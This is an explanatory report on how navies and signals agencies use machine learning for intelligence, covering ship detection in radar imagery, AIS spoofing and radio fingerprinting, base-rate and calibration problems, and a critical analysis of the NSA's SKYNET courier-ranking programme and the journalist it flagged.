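# Machine Learning in Military and Naval Intelligence: Signals, Imagery, All-Source Analysis and the Problem of Assurance

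## How navies turn signals and images into intelligence

Military intelligence is the collection and assessment of information about other countries' forces and other threats for the people who must act on it. At sea, this mostly means finding out where ships are, who controls them and what they are doing. Most ships are harmless, and the few that matter are often made to look like the rest. Navies now do part of this search with machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Engineers might, for instance, supply thousands of radar images that people have labelled as containing ships or not, and an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's answers match the labels.

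Intelligence services divide their work by source. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Intelligence* lists human intelligence from informants, imagery intelligence from hand-held cameras, satellites and anything in between, signals intelligence from intercepted communications, and open-source intelligence from the media and the internet. The UK government's *Doctrine bite size JDP 2-00* adds geospatial intelligence, which ties information to places, and measurement and signature intelligence, which uses physical traces such as the noise of a propeller. Signals intelligence, in its wider sense, also covers radar and other emissions that carry no message. All-source intelligence combines these with databases such as ship registers.

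### More data than analysts

Navies want machine learning mainly because they collect far more data than people can examine. Most large ships carry a transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course by radio. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 222 million AIS messages from 33,635 vessels along the United States coast in a single month in *Pairing AIS with RF*. The volume of imagery is growing faster. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite pictures and maps, kept more than 290 petabytes in cloud storage by May 2025, its then director Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. In testimony to Congress a year later, Bredenkamp (2026) expected the agency's intake to more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (*Defense Intelligence Enterprise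 Posture*).

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's (NGA) stated aim is to track every ship in the Indo-Pacific every day. "We can't hire ourselves out of this problem," said its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (*Remarks as prepared for NGA Director Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth*, 2024). Vice Admiral Jeffrey Trussler had earlier made the same complaint about open-source, signals and underwater acoustic data when he was director of US naval intelligence (Seapower, *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning Top Naval Intelligence Technology Needs, Director Says*).

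These officials' first priority is triage, meaning software that ranks or filters the material so that analysts see the most relevant part first. There is some evidence that it speeds analysts up. NGA's analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. That figure measures throughput, not accuracy, and faster detection creates a new queue of detections to review. By 2025 the agency's models were producing millions of detections a day, and Whitworth described using more AI to sift them.

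### One ship, from radar pulse to decision

Suppose a tanker is crossing the Baltic at night towards an undersea power cable. Its navigation radar is on, and its AIS broadcast gives a position forty miles from its actual one.

A satellite, an aircraft or a warship picks up the tanker's radar, mixed with the pulses of every other radar in range. The receiver records five numbers for each pulse: time of arrival, frequency, length, direction and strength. Software must then sort the pulses by transmitter, a step called de-interleaving. Older programs look for regular intervals between pulses, and they fail when a radar varies its timing or when pulses go missing. Agnihotri and Kaur (2026), in *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, trained a neural network that turns each pulse into a list of 128 numbers, so that pulses from one transmitter end up close together.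 A clustering algorithm then picks out the dense groups. The algorithm doesn't need the number of radars in advance, which matters because a classifier with a fixed list of known radars will always misclassify an unknown one.

The task is far from solved. On simulated streams with about nine active transmitters in each window of 256 pulses, the best version had an F1 score of 0.58 out of 1. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of findings that are true. *Blind Source Separation of Radar Signals in Time Domain Using Deep Learning* (2025) proposes separating the raw mixture of signals before measuring individual pulses, because sorting by pulse may fall short in complex scenes. Whatever the method, a signals analyst has to decide how much weight to give the result, because the same commercial navigation radar may be fitted to a ferry, a tanker or a naval auxiliary.

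A radio detection gives a place and a time but does not identify the source. To identify it, software looks for a ship whose track, the record of its positions, passes close to the detection at the right time. Commercial satellites locate a transmitter to within about a kilometre under good conditions and return about every three hours, so in a busy strait several ships may fit. Grimm and colleagues tested the matching step with simulated detections scattered around real cargo-ship tracks. When more than one ship was a candidate, a simple rule based on distance and time picked the right one in 90% of cases, compared with 86% for the more elaborate statistical model they had built for the task.

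The tanker matches no track because its own AIS broadcast puts it elsewhere. This makes it a dark vessel, a ship that a sensor has detected but nobody can match to an AIS broadcast. Software can report the mismatch but not the reason for it, because a broken transponder, a gap in reception and deliberate deception may all look alike at this stage.

Next a radar satellite passes over. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from radar echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. In images from the European satellite Sentinel-1, where a pixel covers ten metres, a 200-metre tanker is a bright streak about twenty pixels long. Traditional detectors flag anything much brighter than the water around it; newer ones are neural networks. In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations*, Vinge, Belenguer-Plomer and colleagues (2026) used versions of such images compressed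 100 to 1,000 times to reduce data transfer. Given one patch with a ship and one without, their detector scored the patch with the ship higher about 95% of the time. A model located ships over 100 metres long with a median error of around 300 metres. Another identified the most common ship types correctly in 62% of cases, though type was closely tied to length. An image analyst would still check that the streak is a ship and not a platform or a rock, and might ask for a sharper optical image after sunrise.

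The tanker is now one of many odd tracks, and somebody has to decide which to look at. A system called Nordic Warden ranks them for the Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries that activated it after reported damage to the Estlink 2 cable between Finland and Estonia on Christmas Day 2024. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the software combines AIS with other data to calculate the risk from each vessel that enters any of 22 sea areas, follows the suspicious ones and sends warnings. The announcement gives no error rates.

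Such scores often use anomaly detection, the search for departures from normal traffic. *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) mentions one method, which clusters the AIS positions of past traffic so that a ship outside the usual groups stands out. Unusual behavior is not necessarily hostile, since a tanker that slows down over a cable may have engine trouble.

An all-source analyst then combines the radar fix, the image and the false AIS position with the tanker's ownership, its port calls and any human reports. Language models can help to find and summarise older reporting, but the analyst makes the judgement and states how uncertain it is. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) prescribes how British analysts express that uncertainty. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "remote chance" no more than about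 5%. A separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence describes how sound the judgement's basis is. An analyst might write that the tanker is highly likely to be falsifying its position, with moderate confidence because only one satellite pass supports it.

The commander chooses whether to keep watching, call the ship by radio, send an aircraft, or board. A mistake has minor consequences if the commander keeps watching and serious ones if the commander orders a boarding. *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to 'fingerprint' dark fleets in the Pacific* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the US Navy and Coast Guard have boarded and seized stateless or dark oil tankers in several oceans during 2026.

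### Why the sea is a hard place for machine learning

Confirmed labels are scarce. Vinge and colleagues drew 13,000 image crops from their collection, counted the ships in every one by eye, inspected about 2,500 more closely and kept 2,010 that they trusted. For their larger training set they relied on AIS to locate ships, so any ship that was not broadcasting went into the "no ship" class, and a detector that correctly found one would be penalized. This is a problem for navies, which most want to find the ships that are not broadcasting. Operational recordings of radar signals are classified, so open research such as Agnihotri and Kaur's depends on synthetic data. In the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning* (2026), the former naval officer Lauri Vasankari argues that data, more than algorithms, are the main limit on military AI, and cites a model for sonar images that failed because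 the sensor data were poor.

Some ships also deceive the systems that track them. Grimm and colleagues mention a Malaysian-flagged tanker that falsified its AIS position in 2023 while loading and transferring Iranian oil, and tankers that hid visits to Russian ports in 2024. Unlike everyday objects in photographs, smugglers can change how they appear in response to a better classifier.

Weather and distance weaken the signal. SAR can image through cloud, but wind-roughened water also reflects radar and can hide a small boat. Noise causes a similar problem in radio reception. *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell apart 12 radar transmitters of the same model by tiny differences in their hardware. With a strong signal (25 decibels above the noise), the best network had an F1 score above 0.98. At 10 decibels, it scored 0.71 on one kind of pulse and 0.57 on the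 other, and when signal and noise were equally strong, it did little better than guessing.

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), Babick concludes that a warship's AI has to run on the ship's own computers. Satellite links at sea are low-bandwidth and intermittent even in peacetime, an enemy may jam them, and a ship in hiding may not risk transmitting at all. The crew who must check the AI's output often work six hours on and six off for weeks, and there may be very few of them. On a US destroyer or cruiser without an intelligence officer, one senior enlisted specialist is the only intelligence person on board, according to Van Slooten (2023) in *SEMIAC Approved for Senior Enlisted Intelligence Specialists*.

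### Two kinds of error, and why rare targets make them worse

A detector normally gives each ship a score, and somebody sets the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. A false alarm is an alert about a harmless ship, and a miss is a ship that matters but scores below the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless ships that the detector flags. People easily confuse this with the share of alerts that are wrong, but the two can be very different.

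Take a sea area with 10,000 ship tracks a day, of which 10 matter. That proportion, 1 in 1,000, is the base rate: how common the thing sought is among everything examined. Suppose that the detector catches 95% of the ships that matter and has a false alarm rate of 2%. On an average day it produces

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts, and
- 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones.

Of about 209 alerts, then, 9.5 are real, or 1 in 22. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a ship matters once the detector has flagged it:

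P(matters | alert) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 4.5%

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the day's alerts take 35 hours. That workload is manageable for a shore headquarters but too much for a lone specialist on a destroyer.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below shows by how much, assuming for simplicity that the scores of harmless ships and the scores of ships that matter follow bell curves of the same width.

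| Threshold | Ships that matter caught | False alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 8 | 21 | about 1 in 4 |
| Middle (the example) | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 200 | about 1 in 22 |
| Low | 99% | 8.5% | 9.9 | 848 | about 1 in 87 |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one finds, on average, one more ship every two and a half days and adds about 650 false alerts each day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of missing a ship and on what happens after an alert. It may be worthwhile if the response is to take another satellite picture, but not if it is to send a boarding party.

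Researchers often set the threshold differently in tests. Vinge and colleagues chose the one that maximised the share of ships caught minus the false alarm rate. That is a reasonable convention for their test, in which exactly half of the images contained a ship. Applied to the 10,000 tracks, the same formula would count one missed ship as equal to 999 false alarms, a judgement that a commander ought to make knowingly. A balanced test also makes alerts look more reliable than they would be among those tracks. With equal numbers of both kinds of ship, the same detector would be right in 98% of its alerts.

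A second sensor can remove most of these false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examines only the 209 tracks already flagged, it passes about 9 real ones and 4 false ones. More than two in three alerts are then real, although the two detectors together miss about one ship in ten. This is the statistical case for all-source intelligence, but it holds only if the detectors make their mistakes independently, and two systems that rely on the same falsified AIS broadcast will tend to be wrong at the same time.

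### Calibration and distribution shift

Many models attach a probability to each finding. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so 90% of the findings it reports at 90% confidence should be correct. An uncertain but well-calibrated source is much more useful to a commander than a confident but poorly calibrated one.

Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a model learned from images of which half contained a ship of interest, and that among such images it scores at 90%, 90% do contain one, which is odds of 9 to 1. Now the navy uses the model where only 1 image in 1,000 contains such a ship. If the two classes otherwise look the same as before, the odds fall to 9 to 999 and the true probability is 0.9%. An analyst who relied on the model's figure would write "highly likely" in a report where the British scale calls for "remote chance". Engineers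 can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but nobody knows it well for covert activity at sea.

A change in the base rate is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Some shifts are geographical. The ships in the study by Vinge and colleagues came from around twelve American ports, and traffic, ice and fishing fleets are different elsewhere. Other shifts come from data cleaning. Grimm and colleagues needed to know the right answer for every simulated detection, so they removed slow ships from their AIS data and cut tracks wherever there was a long gap. But the ships a navy is looking for typically loiter and go silent, so the 90% result may not hold for them.

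Other shifts are hard to see. A model meant to recognise a radar by its hardware may have learned the quirks of the receiver or of the day of recording instead. White and colleagues built their dataset to expose this. They recorded the same 12 transmitters through four receiver channels, repeated the session the next day, and repeated it again after warming the transmitters on a hot plate at 70 °C. Their published scores come from one channel and one session, so they show what is possible without any shift. They left it to later work to measure how far the scores fall with another receiver, on another day or at another temperature.

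### Validation and assurance

Validation is testing whether a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. A high score on a research dataset is not validation. Validating the tanker detector would mean running it over the Baltic in winter as well as summer, with ships of interest as rare as they are in practice, and measuring what the people on watch did with the alerts.

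Measuring a detector's catch rate is slow when targets are rare. If a trial includes ten confirmed ships of interest and the detector finds all ten, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true catch rate as low as 74%. To support a claim that the rate is at least 95%, the detector would have to find 59 out of 59. Few navies can include that many confirmed smugglers in a trial, and people playing smugglers may not behave like real ones.

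Assurance is the whole body of evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use. It includes validation results, records of where the training data came from, limits on who may change the threshold, training that keeps tired watchkeepers from accepting whatever the screen shows (automation bias), and a plan for when the satellite link fails. Each use needs its own evidence, because a detector that is good enough to choose where to point a satellite next may not be good enough to justify a boarding. The evidence for any use also becomes outdated when smugglers change their habits or engineers update the model.

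### Naval use in 2026

Ranking and detection tools are in daily use ashore. They include Nordic Warden and NGA's part of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for recognising objects in imagery, which had 20,000 active users across the US services by May 2025. Whitworth said the agency had by then formally accredited two AI models for imagery, one of them Maven's. In September 2026 the US Navy's information warfare centre in San Diego announced a contract for Maritime Sentry, a commercial service that combines SAR, optical images and AIS to follow dark vessels across the Pacific. Vantor, which sells the service, told Vincent that the AI "does not replace the operator" but finds what matters faster.

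The use of machine learning aboard ships is less advanced. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that the US Navy tested AI-assisted sonar against submarines during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise in 2026. The centre in San Diego also runs a yearly workshop on naval machine learning, which drew nearly 800 specialists in March. *NIWC Pacific, AFCEA International San Diego host NAML 2026* (Ciciora, 2026) describes the workshop's technical focus as settings with little data, little electrical power and high stakes for safety. The Navy's data and AI strategy of July 2026 begins with more basic work. *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) lists its first two steps as keeping the data from ships' sensors instead of discarding them, and getting those data off the ships when communications are poor.

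## Sorting phone records: the NSA's SKYNET programme

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. By 2012 the agency was testing machine learning for it. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two sets of internal slides about SKYNET, which The Intercept (2015) published in May 2015. Few other public documents show in such detail how an agency tested a triage tool for communications.

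Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier because phone calls could give them away. The couriers still carried phones, and the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one courier through his calling patterns. The NSA's researchers wanted to know whether other couriers used their phones in similar ways.

The main source for their experiment is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide deck dated June 2012. The researchers started with a handful of phones they believed belonged to couriers and looked for others used in the same way. They searched about 55 million "selectors", the NSA's word for identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. (Some people use several numbers, so this isn't quite 55 million people.) They chose not to use call chaining, the older method of starting from a known suspect and following the calls.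 SKYNET could therefore find a courier who had never phoned a known suspect, but it could also flag anyone else who used a phone like a courier.

### From call records to a score

SKYNET used phone metadata, which recorded which phone contacted which, when, and through which cell tower. A second slide deck with the same main title, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), shows that the agency was acquiring these records in bulk from major Pakistani telecom companies. It also lists habits that analysts considered suspicious, such as only receiving calls, often swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, staying away overnight and visiting airports. One query searched for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and another searched for the people whom the traveller called on arrival.

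For the courier experiment, the researchers reduced each phone's records to 80 numbers, or features. One was the count of different cell towers a phone had used, which was higher for the couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day.

The researchers' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked every other phone by its distance from that average. In early tests, its equal error rate, the value at which the miss rate and the false alarm rate match, was 10 to 20%. It did much worse when the researchers compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners. Those were the phones it would have to search, so the earlier comparison group had made the task look too easy.

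The researchers then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones through a series of tests, which might check whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month, and then whether it received more calls than it made. At each step, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the couriers' phones from the others in the training data. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in that data, so a forest combines hundreds of trees, each built from a random sample of the phones and with a random selection of features at each step. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

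### A test with seven couriers

The NSA had seven known courier phones. The researchers held out one at a time, trained the forest on the other six and a random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked how high the held-out phone scored. They used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. The forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers.

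To find more training examples, they then searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these added, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, and the model still missed half of the couriers. The table gives the main results from the slides, with the false alarm rates converted into numbers of phones.

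| Method | False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Equivalent among 55 million phones | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier (all features) | 20% | 11 million | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 | 1 |
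| Random forest, with numbers from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 | 6 |

Seven couriers are far too few to support these error rates. Catching half of them requires a threshold at roughly the score of the fourth-ranked courier. A false alarm rate of 0.18% means that about 180 of the 100,000 random phones scored higher than that courier, and 0.008% means that about 8 did. The apparent twentyfold improvement could therefore come largely from a single courier's phone moving up the ranking. Another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the researchers added the extra numbers. It averages one divided by each courier's rank, so it gives the most weight to couriers near the very top.

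The miss rate is even less certain. If four of seven couriers score above the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 18% to 90%. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 100 couriers.

The seven were not a random sample of all couriers, as even that calculation assumes. They all worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, and the NSA knew about them because it had already identified their phones. A courier careful enough to avoid notice might use a phone differently. The researchers also kept only those extra numbers from the reports whose travel patterns looked interesting, so the forest partly learned what analysts already expected a courier to look like.

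The assumption that the random phones were innocent introduces only a small error, because couriers are so rare. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a sample of 100,000 would contain about two. Two hidden couriers would barely affect a count of 180 false alarms, though they would matter in a count of 8.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, raised the most widely reported objection. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records, its assessment of the fit was worthless. Testing a model on its training data overstates its accuracy, because the model can score well by memorising the records. A random forest might learn that a phone seen at one particular set of towers is a courier's, and classify that phone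 correctly without being able to find any other courier.

The slides show that the researchers avoided this mistake with the seven couriers by leaving each courier's data out of training before scoring it. The slides are less clear about the random phones. If the researchers counted false alarms among the same 100,000 phones they had used for training, the forest had already learned to classify those phones as innocent, and its false alarm rate among the remaining 54.9 million would be higher than the rate in the slides.

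The researchers also ran the forest on all 55 million phones. Nobody knew which of these belonged to couriers, so the researchers counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the NSA already had under surveillance. With the extra training numbers, the top 500 included 21 such phones, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that their approach was promising.

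The ranking was clearly far from random, but a person under surveillance was not necessarily a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and a person identified only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been training examples, because the extra numbers came from the NSA's own reports and the slides do not mention removing them from the count.

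### False alarms among 55 million phones

Press coverage in 2016 focused on how many innocent people the model would flag. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) drew on an analysis by Ars Technica and put the figure at nearly 99,000 for a false alarm rate of 0.18%. The arithmetic is right, and even a rate of 0.008% would give 4,400. Because couriers are so rare, almost all of the flagged phones would belong to other people. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers, to take an illustrative number, the better version of the model would find 50 of them among roughly 4,450 flagged phones, or 1 in 89. The version without the extra numbers would find 50 among about 99,050, or 1 in 1,981.

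The slides give no sign that the NSA meant to act on lists of that length. Its researchers examined the top 100 and the top 500. Seven examples were too few to estimate how many couriers such short lists would miss.

### The journalist at the top of the list

One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide shows his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

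Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and had received recordings of bin Laden's messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist". Letters from bin Laden's compound show al-Qaeda treating Zaidan as a reporter. In one, bin Laden suggested when a planned documentary should appear and asked that Zaidan not interview his family.

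Zaidan's high score is easy to explain, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda travels to the same cities as its couriers and meets some of the same people. The 80 features described a phone's movements and calls but not the reasons for its owner's travel, so more training data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped the model distinguish reporters from couriers.

Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. The NSA's researchers took his high rank as evidence that the model worked, because he was already on a watch list. If the listing was a mistake, the model had reproduced it and made it look independently confirmed. The slides contain no evidence for the listing, and the NSA declined to explain it.

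### Triage or targeting?

Critics feared that a high score could lead to a drone strike, and they had some grounds for this. Other documents from Snowden showed that the US often located drone targets partly through phone metadata, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

Defenders answered that analysts used SKYNET only to decide where to look. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, a legal analysis, attributes this reply to Martin Robbins of *The Guardian*, who questioned whether anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. The analysis considers it much more likely that decision-makers used metadata as one source among several.

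The second NSA deck supports the defenders on this point. In it, the NSA listed its courier models as one input among many and left a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports and decide which to pursue. According to the slides, analysts should then look for common routes and meeting places, identify the phones present at those places at the right times, check for shared contacts and handsets, and compare the results with known suspects.

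This human review reduces but does not remove the danger of a false alarm. Most of the follow-up steps use the same kind of phone records as the original score, so they may repeat its errors. Checking Zaidan's contacts would have turned up real members of al-Qaeda and made him look more suspicious. To clear him, an analyst would have needed other kinds of information, such as his published work. Automation bias is another risk, and a later section discusses experimental evidence on it.

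The legal analysis adds that even a correct score would not have settled whether the US could lawfully attack someone. Under the laws of war, a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, which depends mainly on that person's actions. A model that measures associations and travel can only suggest that someone belongs to a network.

Whether SKYNET ever contributed to a strike is unknown. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results, and the slides describe "preliminary" findings in June 2012 without showing what became of the programme. Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had shown no link between SKYNET and the list. The journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, who had joined the suit after surviving five aerial bombings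 in Syria, was allowed to continue, but an appeals court dismissed his case too (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Neither ruling established whether SKYNET was linked to such a list.

### Triage tools since SKYNET

Signals agencies now speak openly about using AI for triage, though mostly in general terms. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more". He expected analysts to use it soon to evaluate scattered pieces of information, a task that now takes them days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* quotes Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, as saying that her agency is using the most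 advanced AI models to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks faster than ever before".

These officials have disclosed far less about accuracy than the leaked slides did. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was investing in AI to deliver insights faster, but his *Opening Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) contains no error rates or description of how the agency tests its tools. The NSA Office of the Inspector General announced a review, with the Pentagon's inspector general, of how the NSA was bringing AI into signals intelligence (*DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation*, 2021). Neither office appears to have released a full public report.

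The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, consulted people in the field for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a study led by Anna Knack. The study found that machine learning has potential for filtering and ranking material, but that how analysts use the output depends heavily on their expertise and the context. According to UKAuthority, technical work on explaining models has concentrated on the mathematics, which suits data scientists better than analysts or oversight bodies. Knack's team recommended writing a different explanation for each group. It also recommended that analysts help build and test the models and their displays, and that agencies fit the tools into existing workflows and offer analysts support from data scientists.

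Knack described the aim as an "appropriate level of trust", which can mean less trust as well as more. *Trustable AI*, a CIMSEC article on US naval intelligence, likewise argues that analysts should trust a system to the right degree in the right situations, as they would a human teammate. Keast-Butler and the chair of the UK's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote the foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report on what has to be in place before AI-enriched intelligence can inform national security decisions.

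Besides SKYNET's overall false alarm rate, an analyst looking at Zaidan's phone would have needed to know which habits had raised its score, whether journalists and traders with similar habits scored just as high, and how often earlier phones with that score had turned out to belong to couriers. The model itself can provide the first, but the other two require someone to test it on more kinds of innocent people and to record how each investigation ended.

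## Identifying ships by their radio transmitters: the Istanbul Strait study

While SKYNET looked for people by how they used their phones, radio fingerprinting, which White and colleagues tested on radars, identifies the transmitter itself by small flaws in its electronics. It is useful to navies because a ship can broadcast a false identity. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ships passing through the Istanbul Strait (the Bosphorus). Ten days after learning the ships' signals, the detector could still tell most of them from unfamiliar ships, but a mathematical guarantee about its false alarms was wrong by a factor of nearly 200.

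### How to forge a ship's identity

Every AIS message contains a number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), that identifies the ship that sent it. AIS does not protect this number with a password or digital signature, so anyone with a transponder, or with a cheap radio controlled by a computer, can transmit under any MMSI. A forger can impersonate another ship, hide a ship's real identity or invent a ship.

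FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) describes an invented supertanker called "Khat Shekan", Persian for "Line Breaker". In November 2026, during the US naval blockade of Iran, tracking websites showed it crossing the blockade line in the Strait of Hormuz. Within hours the monitoring group TankerTrackers declared the signal a fake, and satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements. Real ships also broadcast false positions. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop broadcast simultaneously from near the Bosphorus and from about 800 kilometres away on 27 August.

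Fingerprinting can expose only some of these false reports, because it identifies the transmitter but doesn't check whether the message is true. If the Pirop's own transponder sent both positions, both signals would have the right fingerprint. The same is true of the tanker in the Baltic example. If a forger uploads a false report directly to a tracking website, there is no radio signal to examine.

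### What marks a transmitter

A perfect AIS transmitter would turn a given message into exactly the same radio wave every time. Real ones deviate slightly because of flaws in their hardware, which editing the message doesn't remove. The oscillator that sets the frequency runs a little fast or slow, and the amplifier distorts the signal. A transmitter also builds its wave from two components that should be equally strong and a quarter of a cycle apart, but never quite are.

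The difficulty is that other things alter the signal too. In simplified form, the receiver picks up

r = h ∗ g(s) + n

where s is the ideal signal for the message, g is the distortion from the transmitter's hardware, h is the effect of the path through the air (the asterisk stands for the way echoes blend together) and n is noise. Only g identifies the ship. The receiver's own flaws are mixed in as well.

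Abdul Razak's team tried to tell ships apart by measuring 14 known hardware flaws in each transmission, but this did little better than guessing. Only the frequency error differed much from ship to ship, and it wasn't enough by itself. A neural network that learned its own features from the raw signal did far better.

### From one burst to an alarm

The team recorded AIS traffic over 13 days in September 2026, using an inexpensive receiver and one fixed antenna above the strait. They enrolled 35 ships from the first session by storing examples of each ship's signals for later comparison. The main test used 67,741 transmissions, or bursts, recorded at least ten days later from those 35 ships and 32 others. The team fixed the detector's settings using data from the first session and kept the test recordings aside until the end.

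The software takes the middle 10.7 milliseconds of each burst, which leaves out the MMSI, and rescales it to remove differences in signal strength. The network, trained to tell the 35 enrolled ships apart, converts this excerpt into a list of 512 numbers. Bursts from the same transmitter should produce similar lists. The software then compares the list with those of 37,876 stored bursts, finds the ten closest, and adds up their distances from it. A large total means that the burst does not resemble those of any enrolled ship.

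To judge whether a burst's total is suspiciously large, the software compares it with the totals of 5,825 genuine bursts that the team had kept out of training. The tail probability p is the share of these with a larger total. If p is 0.01, only 1% of the genuine bursts were more unusual than this one.

One strange burst proves little, since 1% of genuine bursts are that strange. But a moving ship transmits every 2 to 10 seconds, so the software can add up the evidence from all the bursts that claim the same MMSI. It keeps a running sum g, which starts at zero and changes with each burst:

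g = max(0, g + ln(0.095 / p))

A burst with p = 0.01 adds ln(9.5), or about 2.25. One with p = 0.5 subtracts about 1.66. The break-even point is p = 0.095. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a ship can't build up credit through hours of normal behaviour. Here is how it might develop over six bursts:

| Burst | p | Change | Running sum g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.66 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | +2.25 | 2.25 |
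| 3 | 0.5 | −1.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.01 | +2.25 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 0.002 | +3.86 | 6.70 |
| 6 | 0.05 | +0.64 | 7.34 |

The software raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold, h. In the main test h averaged 36.6. Each burst from an unknown ship added 2.22 to g on average, so an alarm should take about 16 or 17 bursts, and the measured median was 16.4. That is between half a minute and three minutes of traffic. No single burst can add more than 6.3, because the smallest possible p is 1 in 5,825. Even the most unusual transmitter therefore has to send at least six bursts to set off an alarm at that threshold.

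### Results after ten days

The study's main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen stretch of traffic from an unknown ship gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stretch from an enrolled ship. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Each stretch, or trial, was 50 consecutive bursts, and its score was the highest value that g reached. Every ship counted equally, however much it transmitted.

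After ten days or more, the running sum had an AUROC of 0.956 (95% confidence interval 0.913 to 0.989). The best method that judged one burst at a time scored 0.899. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the running sum detected 85.3% of the trials from unknown ships, and the single-burst method detected 65.9%.

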